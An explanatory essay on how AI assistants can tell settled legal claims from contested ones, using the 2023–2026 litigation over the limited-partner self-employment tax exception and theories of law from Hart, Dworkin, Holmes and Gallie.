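# How AI systems should answer when the right answer depends on interpretation

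## Settled, contested and unknown answers

Many of the tax, legal and medical questions that people ask AI assistants have an answer that any competent professional would give. Others depend on how to read a statute or a body of evidence, and competent professionals read it differently. For example, a fund manager who is a limited partner under state law and works full time in the business might ask whether they owe self-employment tax on their share of the profits. Part of the answer is settled, but judges have disagreed about the rest for the past three years.

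A limited partnership has at least one general partner, who runs the business and is liable for its debts, and one or more limited partners, who risk only the money they put in. Self-employment tax is the Social Security and Medicare tax that people pay on what they earn by working for themselves. Partners ordinarily owe it on their share of the partnership's profits. In 1977 Congress made an exception, section 1402(a)(13) of the US tax code, for the "income or loss of a limited partner, as such". The exception does not cover guaranteed payments for services, which a partnership pays a partner for work regardless of its profits. Nobody in the litigation disputes that a limited partner owes the tax on these payments. The dispute is over the meaning of "limited partner", which the code does not define.

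The tax at stake can be large. The rate on high earnings is 3.8 percent, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Tax Policy Roundup*, and the Medicare part of the tax has no earnings cap. In the leading case, three partners earned more than $141 million over two years, according to Hedgeweek's *Court rulings threaten longstanding hedge fund self-employment tax strategy*, so the tax at 3.8 percent would be more than $5 million.

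### Three readings of "limited partner"

A reading is a defensible interpretation of a text or body of evidence, together with the answer that follows from it. Courts have adopted three readings of the exception.

Under the liability reading, the exception depends only on legal status. It applies if state law makes someone a limited partner and limits that person's liability, however hard the person works. For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told taxpayers much the same thing. Its instructions for partnership returns defined a limited partner by limited liability alone in 1978 and still did in 2017, as the Fifth Circuit pointed out in *K Alain v. CIR* (2026).

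The passive-investor reading exempts only partners who put in money and leave the work to others. The IRS began a formal campaign against working limited partners in 2018 and won in the U.S. Tax Court in November 2023, in *Soroban Capital Partners LP v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a case about a hedge fund manager. The court reasoned that the words "as such" require more than a state-law label, so a judge has to examine what the partner actually does. In May 2025 the court did so and ruled that Soroban's partners had been too active to qualify, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *The Tax Court in Soroban holds that limited partners were too active*.

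Under the management reading, a limited partner may do some work for the business but may not run it. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, defined a limited partner as one with "no significant role in managing or running a business". Its majority asked what an informed reader would have understood the term to mean in 1977. Law dictionaries of the period describe limited partners as people who contribute capital and take no part in running the business. Under the model partnership act of 1916, which nearly every state had adopted in some form, a limited partner who took part in control of the business became liable for its debts. A 1959 appeals decision suggested that lesser involvement did not create this liability. The wording of the exception also fits badly with a requirement that limited partners do no work, because Congress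 would not have needed to carve out payments for services if no limited partner ever provided any.

The readings lead to different answers for different people. Each person in the table below is a limited partner with limited liability under state law, and the question is whether tax is due on that person's share of the profits.

| Reading | Investor who does no work for the fund | Analyst who works full time and manages nothing | Partner who helps to run the firm |
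|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Passive investor | Exempt | Owes tax | Owes tax |
| Management | Exempt | Probably exempt | Owes tax |

### Where the litigation stands

The Fifth Circuit gave two different answers to the question in 2026. Sirius Solutions, a Houston consulting firm, reported $5,829,402 of business income for 2014, allocated all of it to limited partners and declared no self-employment earnings. The IRS changed that zero to $5,915,918. The Tax Court sided with the IRS in February 2024 because it considered itself bound by *Soroban*. On January 16, 2026, the Fifth Circuit overturned that decision by two votes to one and adopted the liability reading. The full court refused the government's request to rehear the case, but the original three judges agreed to take it up again, a turn that Plante Moran's *Limited partners get some clarity in self employment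 tax dispute* (2026) calls dramatic. On August 12 they withdrew their January opinion and replaced it with the *K Alain* opinion, issued under the firm's new name. KPMG's *Fifth Circuit limited partner self employment income* (2026) explains that limited liability was enough to make someone a limited partner under the January opinion, while the August opinion made the partner's role in management decisive. The judges did not rule on whether the Sirius partners owe the tax, but sent the case back so that the IRS could apply the new definition.

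The Second Circuit, which covers New York and therefore much of the hedge fund industry, upheld the Tax Court's result in *Soroban* on September 17. The three principals had managed investments, sat on governing committees and directed personnel decisions. According to the Real Estate Roundtable, a trade group that filed a brief supporting the taxpayers, the judges also accepted that a partner may provide some services and keep the exemption, as long as the work does not amount to controlling, managing or running the business.

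A third appeal, *Denham Capital Management*, is before the First Circuit, which heard oral argument on February 5, 2026. The judges asked for extra briefing on whether they have jurisdiction, and the law firm Kirkland (2026) warns that they may decide the case without interpreting the exception. The decision was still pending in late October.

Specialists disagree about whether the two appeals court rulings are consistent. Law360's *2nd Circ. Forges Own Path In Limited Partner Tax Ruling* reports that practitioners see differences notable enough to create a split that the IRS, Congress or the Supreme Court must resolve. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, in the title of its podcast episode *Payroll Taxes Part IV* (2026), instead calls the interpretation "suddenly consistent". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the rulings point the same way for a partner who runs a fund but leave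 more room for interpretation for a full-time analyst, whose case could depend on small differences in wording.

The answer also depends on location, because the Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the case next. For a partnership, that generally depends on where its principal office is. Where no appeals court has ruled, the Tax Court's own passive-investor decision remains the starting point. A partner who helps run a firm in Manhattan therefore now has a fairly settled answer, while an analyst in Boston does not.

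### What makes a question contested

A contested question is one on which competent experts who know the same facts and sources defend different answers. A settled claim is one that competent experts would accept without argument, because text, binding authority or evidence fixes it. Authority here means a source that counts in legal argument, such as a statute, a regulation or a court decision. That guaranteed payments for services fall outside the exception is a settled claim. Whether "limited partner" covers the Boston analyst is a contested question, and it can be contested whether or not the law contains a single right answer to it. ("Contestability" also names a person's ability to challenge an automated decision, which is a different matter.)

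The words "the same facts and sources" in the definition exclude disagreements in which one side has not read the statute. The *K Alain* panel clearly meets this condition, because all three judges had the same record, briefs and text. The two in the majority wrote that they were applying the "plain text" and nothing more. Judge James Graves, in dissent, found the text and structure "clear" in the other direction and would have exempted only passive investors. Both sides sound certain, so an assistant cannot tell a settled question from a contested one by how sure the experts sound.

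When an answer is contested, one reading can still be stronger than another. No appeals court supports the liability reading now, though one did in the spring of 2026. A lawyer can still argue for it in the First Circuit by citing the old IRS instructions, but a client who relies on it takes a much bigger risk than in February.

### Four other reasons for doubt

An assistant may hesitate over the manager's question for reasons unrelated to any dispute among experts. Each reason needs a different kind of reply, and "it depends" is a poor reply in every case.

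*The manager does not mention whether the job includes a seat on the committee that runs the firm.* Here the answer depends on facts the user has not given. The original question has the same gap, since a person can work full time at a fund without managing it. A tax lawyer would need to ask for the missing facts, and the assistant should either ask too or give the answer for each case. The type of business also matters. Kirkland notes that the Fifth Circuit left open whether members of limited liability companies can use the exception at all, so if the fund is one, the answer also depends on another contested question.

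The assistant has no record of whether the Second Circuit has ruled in *Soroban*. This is model uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from the system's own limits. The ruling exists, and any tax lawyer could find it quickly. The assistant should search for it, or admit that it doesn't know and tell the manager where to look. It would be false to answer that experts disagree, though that answer is tempting because it makes a gap in knowledge look like scholarly caution.

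*The manager read in February 2026 that limited liability alone is enough in Texas.* That was correct at the time, but the law changed in August. EY's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rejects Tax Court limitation* (2026) reported the January holding accurately four days after the decision and warned that the issue was "far from settled". Articles from January and September may therefore contradict each other even if their writers don't disagree. The manager needs the current rule, its date, and a plain statement that the earlier opinion no longer stands. Outdated law is a particular hazard for language models, because a model whose training text ends in spring 2026 could repeat the January rule and have excellent sources for it. Newer text does not always fix this. Hedgeweek, relaying the Wall Street Journal in October, described the August ruling as supporting the government's position. The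 Fifth Circuit did drop the reading that the government liked least, but it also rejected the passive-investor test and threw out the IRS's victory in the Tax Court.

*The manager is under audit and asks whether the IRS will settle for half.* The outcome depends on what particular officials decide, so even perfect agreement about the statute would not answer the question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who once ran a hedge fund and had used the limited-partner approach, reportedly settled with the government over this tax in the summer of 2026, but another taxpayer can infer little from that about the terms on offer. The manager needs a forecast, with reasons and a rough probability. A question about how the First Circuit will rule also needs a forecast, because a lawyer might feel sure of what the exception means and still have no idea whether the judges will reach it.

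Real questions usually involve several of these doubts, so it helps to address them in order. The assistant can first check that its knowledge of the law is current, then find out where the firm is and what the manager does there. These two steps are often enough. If the manager replies that the firm is in New York and that the job includes hiring, firing and a vote on the management committee, the Second Circuit's ruling covers the case and little is left to dispute. The assistant has a contested question to explain only if a doubt remains after both steps.

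### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Ambiguity is one way that words can leave a question open. An ambiguous expression has several distinct meanings, as "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. "Limited partner" can mean a legal status, which a person holds under state law and a partnership agreement, or a role, which a person plays by staying out of running the business. The Fifth Circuit's January and August opinions differ mainly because the judges chose the status meaning in January and the role meaning in August.

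A vague expression has one meaning with unclear edges. Everyone understands "tall", but nobody can name the height at which it begins. The Fifth Circuit replaced an ambiguity with a vague word when it chose the role. A limited partner cannot have a "significant" part in management, but the court does not define "significant" and gives little guidance on how much involvement in strategy, committees, staffing or client relations is too much, as the law firm Debevoise points out in *Fifth Circuit Revises Sirius* (2026). Some cases are clear. Soroban's principals ran their firm, while an investor who puts in money and does no work for the fund has no part in running it. A partner who interviews job candidates and comments on strategy twice a year falls somewhere between them, and dictionaries cannot settle whether that involvement is significant.

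Open texture is the feature of general words that leaves their application to some cases undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the phrase in the 1940s, and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought it into the theory of law. Hart's example, from a 1958 essay and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, Hart argued, the word's meaning does not settle the answer, and somebody has to decide whether the case is close enough to the plain ones in the respects that matter. More careful drafting would help only up to a point, because no legislator can foresee everything that people will later bring to the park,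 such as delivery robots.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied the same year with the case of a group of citizens who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that readers need to know a rule's purpose to interpret even words that seem clear. An assistant therefore can't assume that an answer is settled because the statute uses a familiar word.

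The history of the limited-partner exception resembles Hart's example. In 1977 the status and the role usually went together, since a limited partner who took control of the business could lose the protection from its debts, so Congress had little reason to say which of the two it meant. State law later allowed limited partners to do much more without losing that protection, and some fund managers came to hold the status while running the firm. The exception had not been amended, and its wording did not clearly cover them.

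### Why a reply can look equally sure throughout

A large language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, then selects one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of writing, and then train it further towards answers that people or automated graders rate highly. The probabilities do not measure whether the finished statement is true or whether tax lawyers agree about it. Many current models search the web or work through a problem at length before they reply, which can reveal a dispute, but they still write the reply token by token and in the same even prose. An assistant can write that guaranteed payments for services are taxable, which no one disputes, and then that a full-time analyst's profit share is exempt,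 which it would not be under the Tax Court's 2023 test. The two sentences will have the same grammar and tone, so the manager cannot tell which claim is disputed unless the assistant says so.

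## Whether a contested question has a right answer

An assistant that tells the Boston analyst about the dispute must also decide whether to say that there is no answer yet, that one reading is better than the others, or that a court will probably rule a certain way. Each claim fits a different theory of what law is. Legal philosophers have argued over these theories for more than a century, and the choice between them affects what an adviser can honestly tell a client.

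The analyst is a useful test case because the passive-investor and management readings lead to different answers for someone who works full time at a fund and manages nothing. The First Circuit, whose rulings cover Massachusetts, has not chosen between the two readings.

### "There is no answer yet"

Hart thought that existing legal rules sometimes do not settle a case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argues that the judge then has discretion, meaning a choice that the rules do not dictate. Good reasons can support the result, such as a close resemblance to the plain cases, but Hart insists that it is still "in effect a choice". He had been working on the idea since at least 1956, when he wrote an essay at Harvard. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes discretion in that essay as a middle ground between arbitrary choice and applying a fixed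 rule.

Hart's strongest argument is that lawmakers cannot prevent such cases because they cannot foresee every situation and have not decided what they want in the ones they never imagined. In the park example, the people who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars and buses, but they never chose between quiet and a child's electric toy car. Rules of interpretation help only partly, because they also use general words that need interpreting. Congress in 1977 could easily distinguish an investor who stays out of the business from a general partner who runs it, but it did not say what should happen to a limited partner who works sixty hours a week and manages nobody.

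One objection is that judges, including those on both sides of *K Alain*, rarely describe themselves as choosing. Hart expected this, and remarks that courts often deny having any creative role while exercising one. Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, raised a more serious objection about fairness in "Hard Cases" (1975). He argued that if judges make new law, the losing side is penalized for breaching a duty that did not exist when it acted. The Sirius dispute is about income from 2014, so if the Fifth Circuit chose its definition in August 2026, the partners face a rule made twelve years after they earned the money.

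Hart can weaken this objection but not remove it. He contrasts ordinary games with an imaginary one called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In an ordinary game the scorer's ruling is final, but the scoring rule has a settled core and the scorer can still get it wrong. Hart thinks judges are in the same position. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that this comparison still allows judges some discretion, though less than the scorer has in the imaginary game. So when a case falls outside the settled core, the loser can still complain that the judge applied a new rule.

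On Hart's account, an adviser can tell the analyst that the statute's words do not settle the case and that the First Circuit has yet to choose an interpretation. The adviser cannot say flatly that the analyst is exempt, because no rule on the point exists yet. "No answer yet" would be wrong for guaranteed payments, which fall within the core. It would also be incomplete for the analyst, because the Tax Court will apply its existing test unless the First Circuit rejects it. Hart also allows forecasts, and writes that where a rule is open, often the only useful answer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do".

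### "The better view is"

Dworkin believed that a legal question nearly always has a right answer, even when lawyers cannot agree on it. In *No Right Answer?* (1978, later republished as "Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?"), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is split over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Dworkin spends most of the essay arguing against the reasons people give for thinking that the question has no right answer.

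Vagueness is one of those reasons. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect depends on more than what its words mean, because courts also have ways of handling unclear words. If judges let a statute change the law only where its words clearly apply, Tom's contract would be valid even though "sacrilegious" is vague. Likewise, if courts read every unclear tax exemption against the taxpayer, the analyst would owe the tax however vague "limited partner" is. Lawyers disagree about which rules of interpretation to use, but then the doubt comes from their disagreement rather than from vagueness, and Dworkin has to show that a disputed claim can still be true.

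Dworkin's opponents rely on what he calls the demonstrability thesis. It holds that a claim can be true only if any rational person who understood it, and who knew all the physical facts and what people thought and did, would have to accept it. Dworkin tests the thesis with a literary game in which Dickens scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were real. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever makes the best sense of what Dickens wrote, so they can debate whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. They cannot prove their conclusions, but they often agree, and they can recognise a good argument on the other side. A sceptical philosopher who told them these questions had no right answers, then joined the game for an afternoon, would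 probably form opinions too and have reasons for them.

Dworkin thinks that American and British law resembles the looser game. In his view, a claim of law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it better than its opposite. He judges a justification partly by fit, which is roughly how much of the settled law someone who accepted that justification would have enacted. If two fit equally well, he prefers the one that is better as political morality. In a developed legal system with thousands of settled rules, he expects ties to be "so rare as to be exotic".

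The analyst's lawyer could compare two theories of the statute. One is that Congress wanted to exempt partners who do not run the business, which explains why the statute makes an exception for payments for services and fits both appeals court rulings. The other is that Congress wanted to tax rewards for work but not returns on investment. This theory gives the words "as such" a purpose and fits the Tax Court's decision, and many people would think it fair for the analyst to pay the tax on earnings from a full-time job. After comparing the two, the lawyer could tell the analyst that exemption is the better view, explain why, and add that other competent lawyers disagree.

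The main difficulty is that a right answer may exist without anyone being able to show which it is. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, explains that the theory depends on most evaluative questions having right answers, and Dworkin accepts that a moral sceptic will see no use in the test of political morality. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin develops an image of judges as authors who take turns writing the chapters of one novel. Each chapter has to fit what came before and make the whole novel as good as it can be. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) praises the idea but questions how useful it is in practice. The doubt seems fair, because the majority and the dissent in *K Alain* could each say that theirs was the better next chapter. "The better view" is therefore the conclusion of an argument, and an adviser who has not worked through that argument is not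 entitled to use the phrase, even if the conclusion is correct.

### "A court will probably"

Many clients care more about what will happen to them than about the best justification of the tax code. *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address by the future Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, builds a theory of law on this interest. Holmes asks his audience to look at law as a bad man would, someone who has no interest in ethics but wants to avoid fines and prison. Such a man wants to know what the courts will do, and Holmes says that "prophecies" of what they will do are all he means by the law. In his view, a legal duty is a prediction that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it in court.

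The theory explains well why advice varies from place to place. Three analysts with identical jobs in Houston, Manhattan and Boston live under the same federal statute but may get different tax bills, and the bad man would see nothing further to explain. Holmes also explains dissent convincingly. He thinks that judges in a split court have usually weighed competing social interests differently, often without realising it, and that more careful logic would not bring them to agree. Lawyers often talk instead as if one side must have made a mistake in its reasoning.

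A statement of law cannot be only a prediction of what courts will do, because a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to guess their own ruling. Hart makes this point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* and adds that predictions depend on rules. People can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because they know that the player accepts the rule. The prediction view also misjudges advice given before the law changes. An adviser who told a Texas client in February 2026 that limited liability was enough was reporting the law correctly. If the statement was a prediction of how the courts would treat the client, it turned out to be false in August. Most lawyers would say instead that the statement was true and the law later changed.

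An adviser who follows Holmes can tell the analyst that the First Circuit will probably allow the exemption if it reaches the question, since two other appeals courts now accept that a limited partner may do some work. The court may not reach it, because the judges may decide *Denham* on jurisdiction alone. The adviser should also have some reason to trust their own forecasts.

The evidence on this is mixed for AI systems. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion of the Court and one dissent. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models sided with the Court 91 percent of the time. The Court had already decided these cases, so the models may have remembered some of the results. In a harder task, the models predicted an unnamed justice's vote from a profile of that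 justice's legal philosophy, including views on natural law and legal positivism. Each case included a justice from each side, so a model without the profile would score 50 percent. With the profile, the models averaged 62 percent, and the best reached 71 percent. A model cannot remember the result of a pending appeal, so an assistant's forecast for the First Circuit deserves much less trust than the 91 percent figure might suggest.

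### Disputes that no court can end

A Supreme Court ruling would end the argument over what "limited partner" means in the tax code, but some other arguments would continue whatever any court said. Gallie (1956) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people who properly use the concepts of art, democracy, social justice and a Christian life will always disagree about their proper use. He illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their own team "the champions". All the teams learned the game by imitating the same admired predecessors, but each copied a different strength.

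Gallie's strongest argument is that such a dispute can be rational even though nobody will win it. Suppose the speed team performs superbly. A wavering supporter of the direction team changes sides, its loyal supporters feel slightly shaken, and supporters of more distant teams take notice. The same evidence has affected them all, and the waverer had a good reason to switch. Gallie concludes that a person can reasonably keep or change their use of a contested concept without any general principle that proves that use best.

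A critic could reply that the supporters are confused, and that "the champions" has several meanings that someone should separate. To meet this objection, Gallie adds two conditions to his first five. The rival users must trace the concept to a shared model whose authority they all accept, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or develops what they admire in that model. The second condition is hard to establish, and Gallie admits that his defence is "conditional in the extreme".

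"Limited partner" does not meet Gallie's conditions. The first requires that the term credit someone with a valued achievement, and nobody earns praise for being a limited partner. The dispute over the status and the role looks much more like two meanings that need to be separated. Gallie also says that a dispute over an essentially contested concept never ends in a "judicial knock-out", but the Supreme Court could deliver one here. An assistant would therefore be wrong to tell the analyst that people will always disagree about the term.

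Whether the tax is fair is a separate question. Gallie finds two strands in social justice, one that rewards merit and one that secures a decent life for everyone who co-operates. People who emphasise different strands may still disagree about taxing fund partners after every court has ruled. Dworkin's test of political morality brings that disagreement into legal argument. Gallie would let a speaker defend one view of fairness, provided the speaker treats rival views as a lasting source of useful criticism. He also notes that people often cannot stay uncommitted. The adviser can stay neutral, but the analyst has to file a tax return that either includes the profit share as self-employment income or leaves it out.

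### Does disagreement rule out a flat answer?

One could argue that no adviser should state one reading of a contested question as fact. Experts who share the same sources disagree about whether the analyst is exempt, and the adviser has no decisive reason to trust one side. So an adviser who says without qualification that the analyst is exempt claims too much.

Saying that experts disagree is accurate for a client in Boston but can mislead one elsewhere. A Manhattan tax lawyer may think the Second Circuit got *Soroban* wrong and still tell a client that the ruling governs. Disagreement matters for advice only when it is about what the client owes, and lawyers who disagree about whether the court was right can still agree on that.

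The claim about trust is harder to assess. Philosophers have debated a general version of it, called peer disagreement. Peers are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In a 2007 article, David Christensen imagined two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. It seems obvious that both should become less confident. In the same year, Adam Elga defended a general rule, the equal weight view, that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. An adviser who followed this rule and found equally able experts on each side of the analyst's case would end up close to undecided.

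Defenders of the steadfast view think a person may sometimes keep their own judgement. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what someone should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one of two peers has weighed the evidence correctly, the other's mistake gives the first no reason to give way. Peter van Inwagen kept his belief about free will although David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, knew all the same arguments and rejected it. Van Inwagen suspected he had some insight he could not put into words. Dworkin similarly argues that a critic who has followed the debate in the literary game and formed an opinion need not drop it after leaving the game.

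Even Elga allows an exception for tangled disputes, in which the two sides also disagree about many connected questions and so may not regard each other as peers. Judges are often in this position. Zheng and colleagues based their test on the observation that judges with the same statutes and precedents can differ because they weigh text, purpose, precedent and moral principle differently. A judge who thinks a colleague generally relies too much on dictionaries has some reason to discount the colleague's view of what "limited partner" means.

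The trouble with the steadfast view is that both sides can use it. Judge Graves and the *K Alain* majority could each say that they had weighed the evidence correctly, and at least one of them would be mistaken without feeling any different. Judges have no equivalent of the calculator that the friends in the restaurant can use to check their sums. The view also justifies keeping a judgement only if someone has made one. An assistant that has repeated a law firm's summary has not made a judgement, and an assistant that gives a different answer each time the analyst asks has no stable judgement to keep.

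The steadfast view weakens the argument without defeating it. A careful speaker may have a good reason to trust one side without having a decisive one, and a good reason is enough to justify saying "the better view is". The argument also needs an account of what flat statements convey before it can support its conclusion about them. Timothy Williamson has argued that people should assert only what they know. By that standard, a lawyer might reasonably believe that the analyst is exempt but still not be entitled to say so flatly. Advocates make flat claims about disputed law in court without misleading anyone, because everyone there expects the other side to reply. The analyst who reads a chatbot's answer at home has no such warning that the claim is disputed. The argument therefore applies to advice for people who cannot see the dispute, but not to legal briefs.

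### What an adviser should disclose on any theory

An adviser should tell the analyst plainly that guaranteed payments for services are taxable, whichever theory of law is correct. Hart would place this rule in the settled core of the law, Dworkin would include it in the law that any good justification must fit, and Holmes would consider it a very safe prediction of how courts would rule. Gallie's theory gives no reason to doubt it either.

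The adviser should also say that the Tax Court's test would tax the analyst's profit share and that the First Circuit could reject that test. An adviser who follows Hart needs these facts to show where settled law ends, one who follows Dworkin needs them to show the obstacles to the favoured view, and one who follows Holmes needs them to support the forecast. All three must also name the court and the date, because a new ruling can change their answers.

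The three phrases also need to stay distinct. A lawyer may think that Judge Graves had the better argument and still expect the First Circuit to side with the other appeals courts. If this lawyer says "you are probably exempt", the analyst cannot tell whether "probably" refers to the strength of the legal argument or to how the court is likely to vote.

An adviser's other duties depend on the theory. Dworkin's theory gives an adviser the most reason to offer a best view of the law, and the adviser can answer the question of law without giving the probability of each ruling. For Hart, that probability is useful, and an adviser's preference in an open case is a suggestion about how the court should choose. Holmes's adviser has to give the probability, and the adviser's own preference matters only if judges are likely to share it. Only Gallie's theory calls for a warning that the dispute will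 never end, and only for concepts such as fairness.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges because both interpret language and decide among possible courses of action. The comparison is misleading for an assistant that advises the analyst, because the assistant's choice, unlike a judge's, cannot change what the analyst owes. In Hart's game, the assistant would be a player who calls out the score but has no power to settle it. It should not present its own preference as though that preference filled the gap in the law.

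An assistant is safer saying "the courts have not settled this" than "there is no right answer". Hart, Dworkin and Holmes could all accept the first statement, but Dworkin spent much of his career arguing against the second. An assistant that states the second as fact is taking a side in the dispute over whether unsettled legal questions have right answers.

Medicine needs different wording, because a court ruling cannot change whether a treatment works. When doctors disagree about whether a drug prolongs life, "no answer yet" means that nobody has run a good enough trial. If a trial shows that the drug adds three months of life but causes severe nausea, patients may still disagree about whether to take it, and another trial would not settle that disagreement.

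## Telling settled claims from arguable ones

An assistant that calls a whole answer "settled" or "disputed" will usually be wrong about part of it. A full reply to the fund manager mixes rules that every tax lawyer accepts with interpretations that courts still dispute, and it may also rely on assumptions about a job that the manager has barely described. The assistant should therefore label each claim separately, treating a claim as arguable if it answers a contested question.

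Suppose an assistant sends the manager this reply:

> Partners normally owe self-employment tax on their share of the profits. Limited partners are exempt, except on guaranteed payments for services. Your monthly payment is a guaranteed payment. Being a limited partner under state law is not enough to exempt your profit share, although a limited partner who works full time and manages nothing is exempt. You have a significant role in running the firm, and managing it through the general partner makes no difference, so you owe the tax on your profit share.

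The eight claims in this reply have different standing.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partners normally owe the tax on their profit share | Settled | The wording of section 1402(a) |
| The exception covers a limited partner's profit share but not guaranteed payments for services | Settled | The wording of section 1402(a)(13) |
| The monthly payment is a guaranteed payment | Depends on missing facts | The firm may or may not pay it regardless of profits |
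| State-law status alone does not exempt the profit share | Settled in Texas and New York, arguable in Boston | Two appeals courts have ruled, but the First Circuit has not |
| A limited partner who works full time and manages nothing is exempt | Arguable | The Tax Court's test would tax this person, while the two appeals courts leave room for an exemption |
| This manager has a significant role in running the firm | Depends on missing facts | The manager described hours and not duties |
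| Managing through the general partner makes no difference | Arguable in Texas | The Fifth Circuit did not analyse this arrangement |
| The manager owes the tax on the profit share | Depends on missing facts | The answer needs the firm's location and the manager's duties |

The claim about the general partner concerns the arrangement in most fund management companies, where the principals hold limited partnership interests and also belong to the general partner that runs the business. They can argue that they manage the firm only as members of the general partner. The Tax Court rejected this argument in *Soroban* in 2025, according to Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit Withdraws Sirius Solutions Opinion and Adopts New Significant Role Standard*. The court found the partners' profit shares too large to be a return on their investment, which suggested that the money was payment for their work. A manager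 in Houston can still make the argument, and its strength depends partly on how much capital the manager put in, but the reply included no question about this.

Courts also separate the meaning of a rule from the facts of a case. The Tax Court adopted its passive-investor test in 2023 without setting out how to apply it. The two sides then gathered evidence about the partners' roles and submitted the case for decision in August 2024, according to Grant Thornton's *Partners fail to qualify for exception in Soroban case*. An assistant that could state the test correctly in 2023 still could not have told Soroban's partners whether they owed the tax.

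An arguable claim in a reply makes the conclusion less certain only if the conclusion depends on that claim. Suppose the manager works in New York and admits to running the firm. The claim about people who manage nothing is still arguable, but it does not affect this manager's tax. An assistant that hedges the whole answer because of that claim makes a fairly clear conclusion seem doubtful.

Rewording a claim can also change whether it is settled or arguable. "A limited partner is a passive investor" is arguable, while "the Tax Court treats a limited partner as a passive investor" is a settled fact about a court. An assistant could attribute every interpretation this way and make each sentence of its reply settled, but the manager would still need to know which court's interpretation applies to the firm.

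### Signs that professionals use

To tell whether a claim is settled, lawyers look for binding authority on it, meaning a source that the court hearing the case must follow. Such authority can still be overturned. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) gives an example. In 1992 the First Circuit decided that a floating construction platform was not a vessel. It later treated that ruling as settling the status of a dredge, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that the dredge was a vessel. Binding authority may also settle a rule but leave open how it applies to a particular case. Judges in Texas must follow *K Alain*, for example, but they still have to decide what counts as a "significant" role.

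Conflict between courts is a common sign of an arguable claim, but a conflict over reasoning matters to a client only if it changes the result on that client's facts. The Fifth Circuit described the Tax Court's test as "divorced from statutory text". Within a week, the government told the First and Second Circuits that the new opinion was consistent with the Tax Court's standard, and Proskauer considers it unclear whether the two tests would ever produce different results on the same facts. The Fifth Circuit thought the Tax Court's test appeared to forbid even the most minor involvement in the business, but Plante Moran points out that in 2017 the Tax Court ruled for a minority member of a limited liability company who attended quarterly partner meetings and had no part in daily management.

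Professionals also sensibly distrust an agency's position once courts have rejected it, but a taxpayer can defeat the agency's interpretation and still owe the money. This may happen to the Sirius partners, since Proskauer thinks their case may well end as it would have under the Tax Court's approach. The Fifth Circuit's rejection of the passive-investor test is also not binding outside its three states.

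A question that no court has decided may be open, or it may be too easy to be worth litigating. An investor who does no work for a fund is exempt under all three readings, so neither side has a reason to go to court. A question can also be undecided in one court and decided in another. The Fifth Circuit has not ruled on whether members of limited liability companies can use the exception, but the Tax Court has applied its own test to them, according to Plante Moran.

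A repealed or overruled source should lose its authority, but a reader may not notice the change. The Fifth Circuit issued its January and August opinions under the same docket number, and a copy of the January opinion saved in February won't show that it was later withdrawn. A reader who knows about the withdrawal may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The withdrawal did not restore the Tax Court's test in Texas, because the Fifth Circuit rejected that test in its August opinion as well. It also did not affect the claim that guaranteed payments are taxable, which rests on the statute.

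Judges' votes are weaker evidence than they look of whether a legal question is settled. Judges may dissent without disagreeing about the law. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a case about a police chase, Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens dissented mainly because he disagreed with his colleagues about how much danger a video showed. A unanimous decision may also not last. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), every justice voted to uphold a law that punished adultery more severely when one partner was Black and the other white, but the Court abandoned that reasoning in 1964.

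### Why people misjudge agreement

Even experts can misjudge whether a text is clear if they skip these signs and trust their own sense of it. The Fifth Circuit's two opinions show the risk. In January, Judge Andrew Oldham wrote for the majority that dictionaries and the agencies' longstanding views "all point in one direction", as Bloomberg Government's *Narrow Self-Employment Tax Analysis Nixed by Appeals Court* reported. In August, the same two-judge majority wrote that "all relevant sources suggest" a different meaning, although the statute had not changed.

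Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson studied one cause of such misplaced confidence in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008). They asked people to decide what the disputed wording of a contract meant, then to estimate how many others would read it the same way. People tended to overestimate how many agreed with them, and judges made the same mistake as people without legal training.

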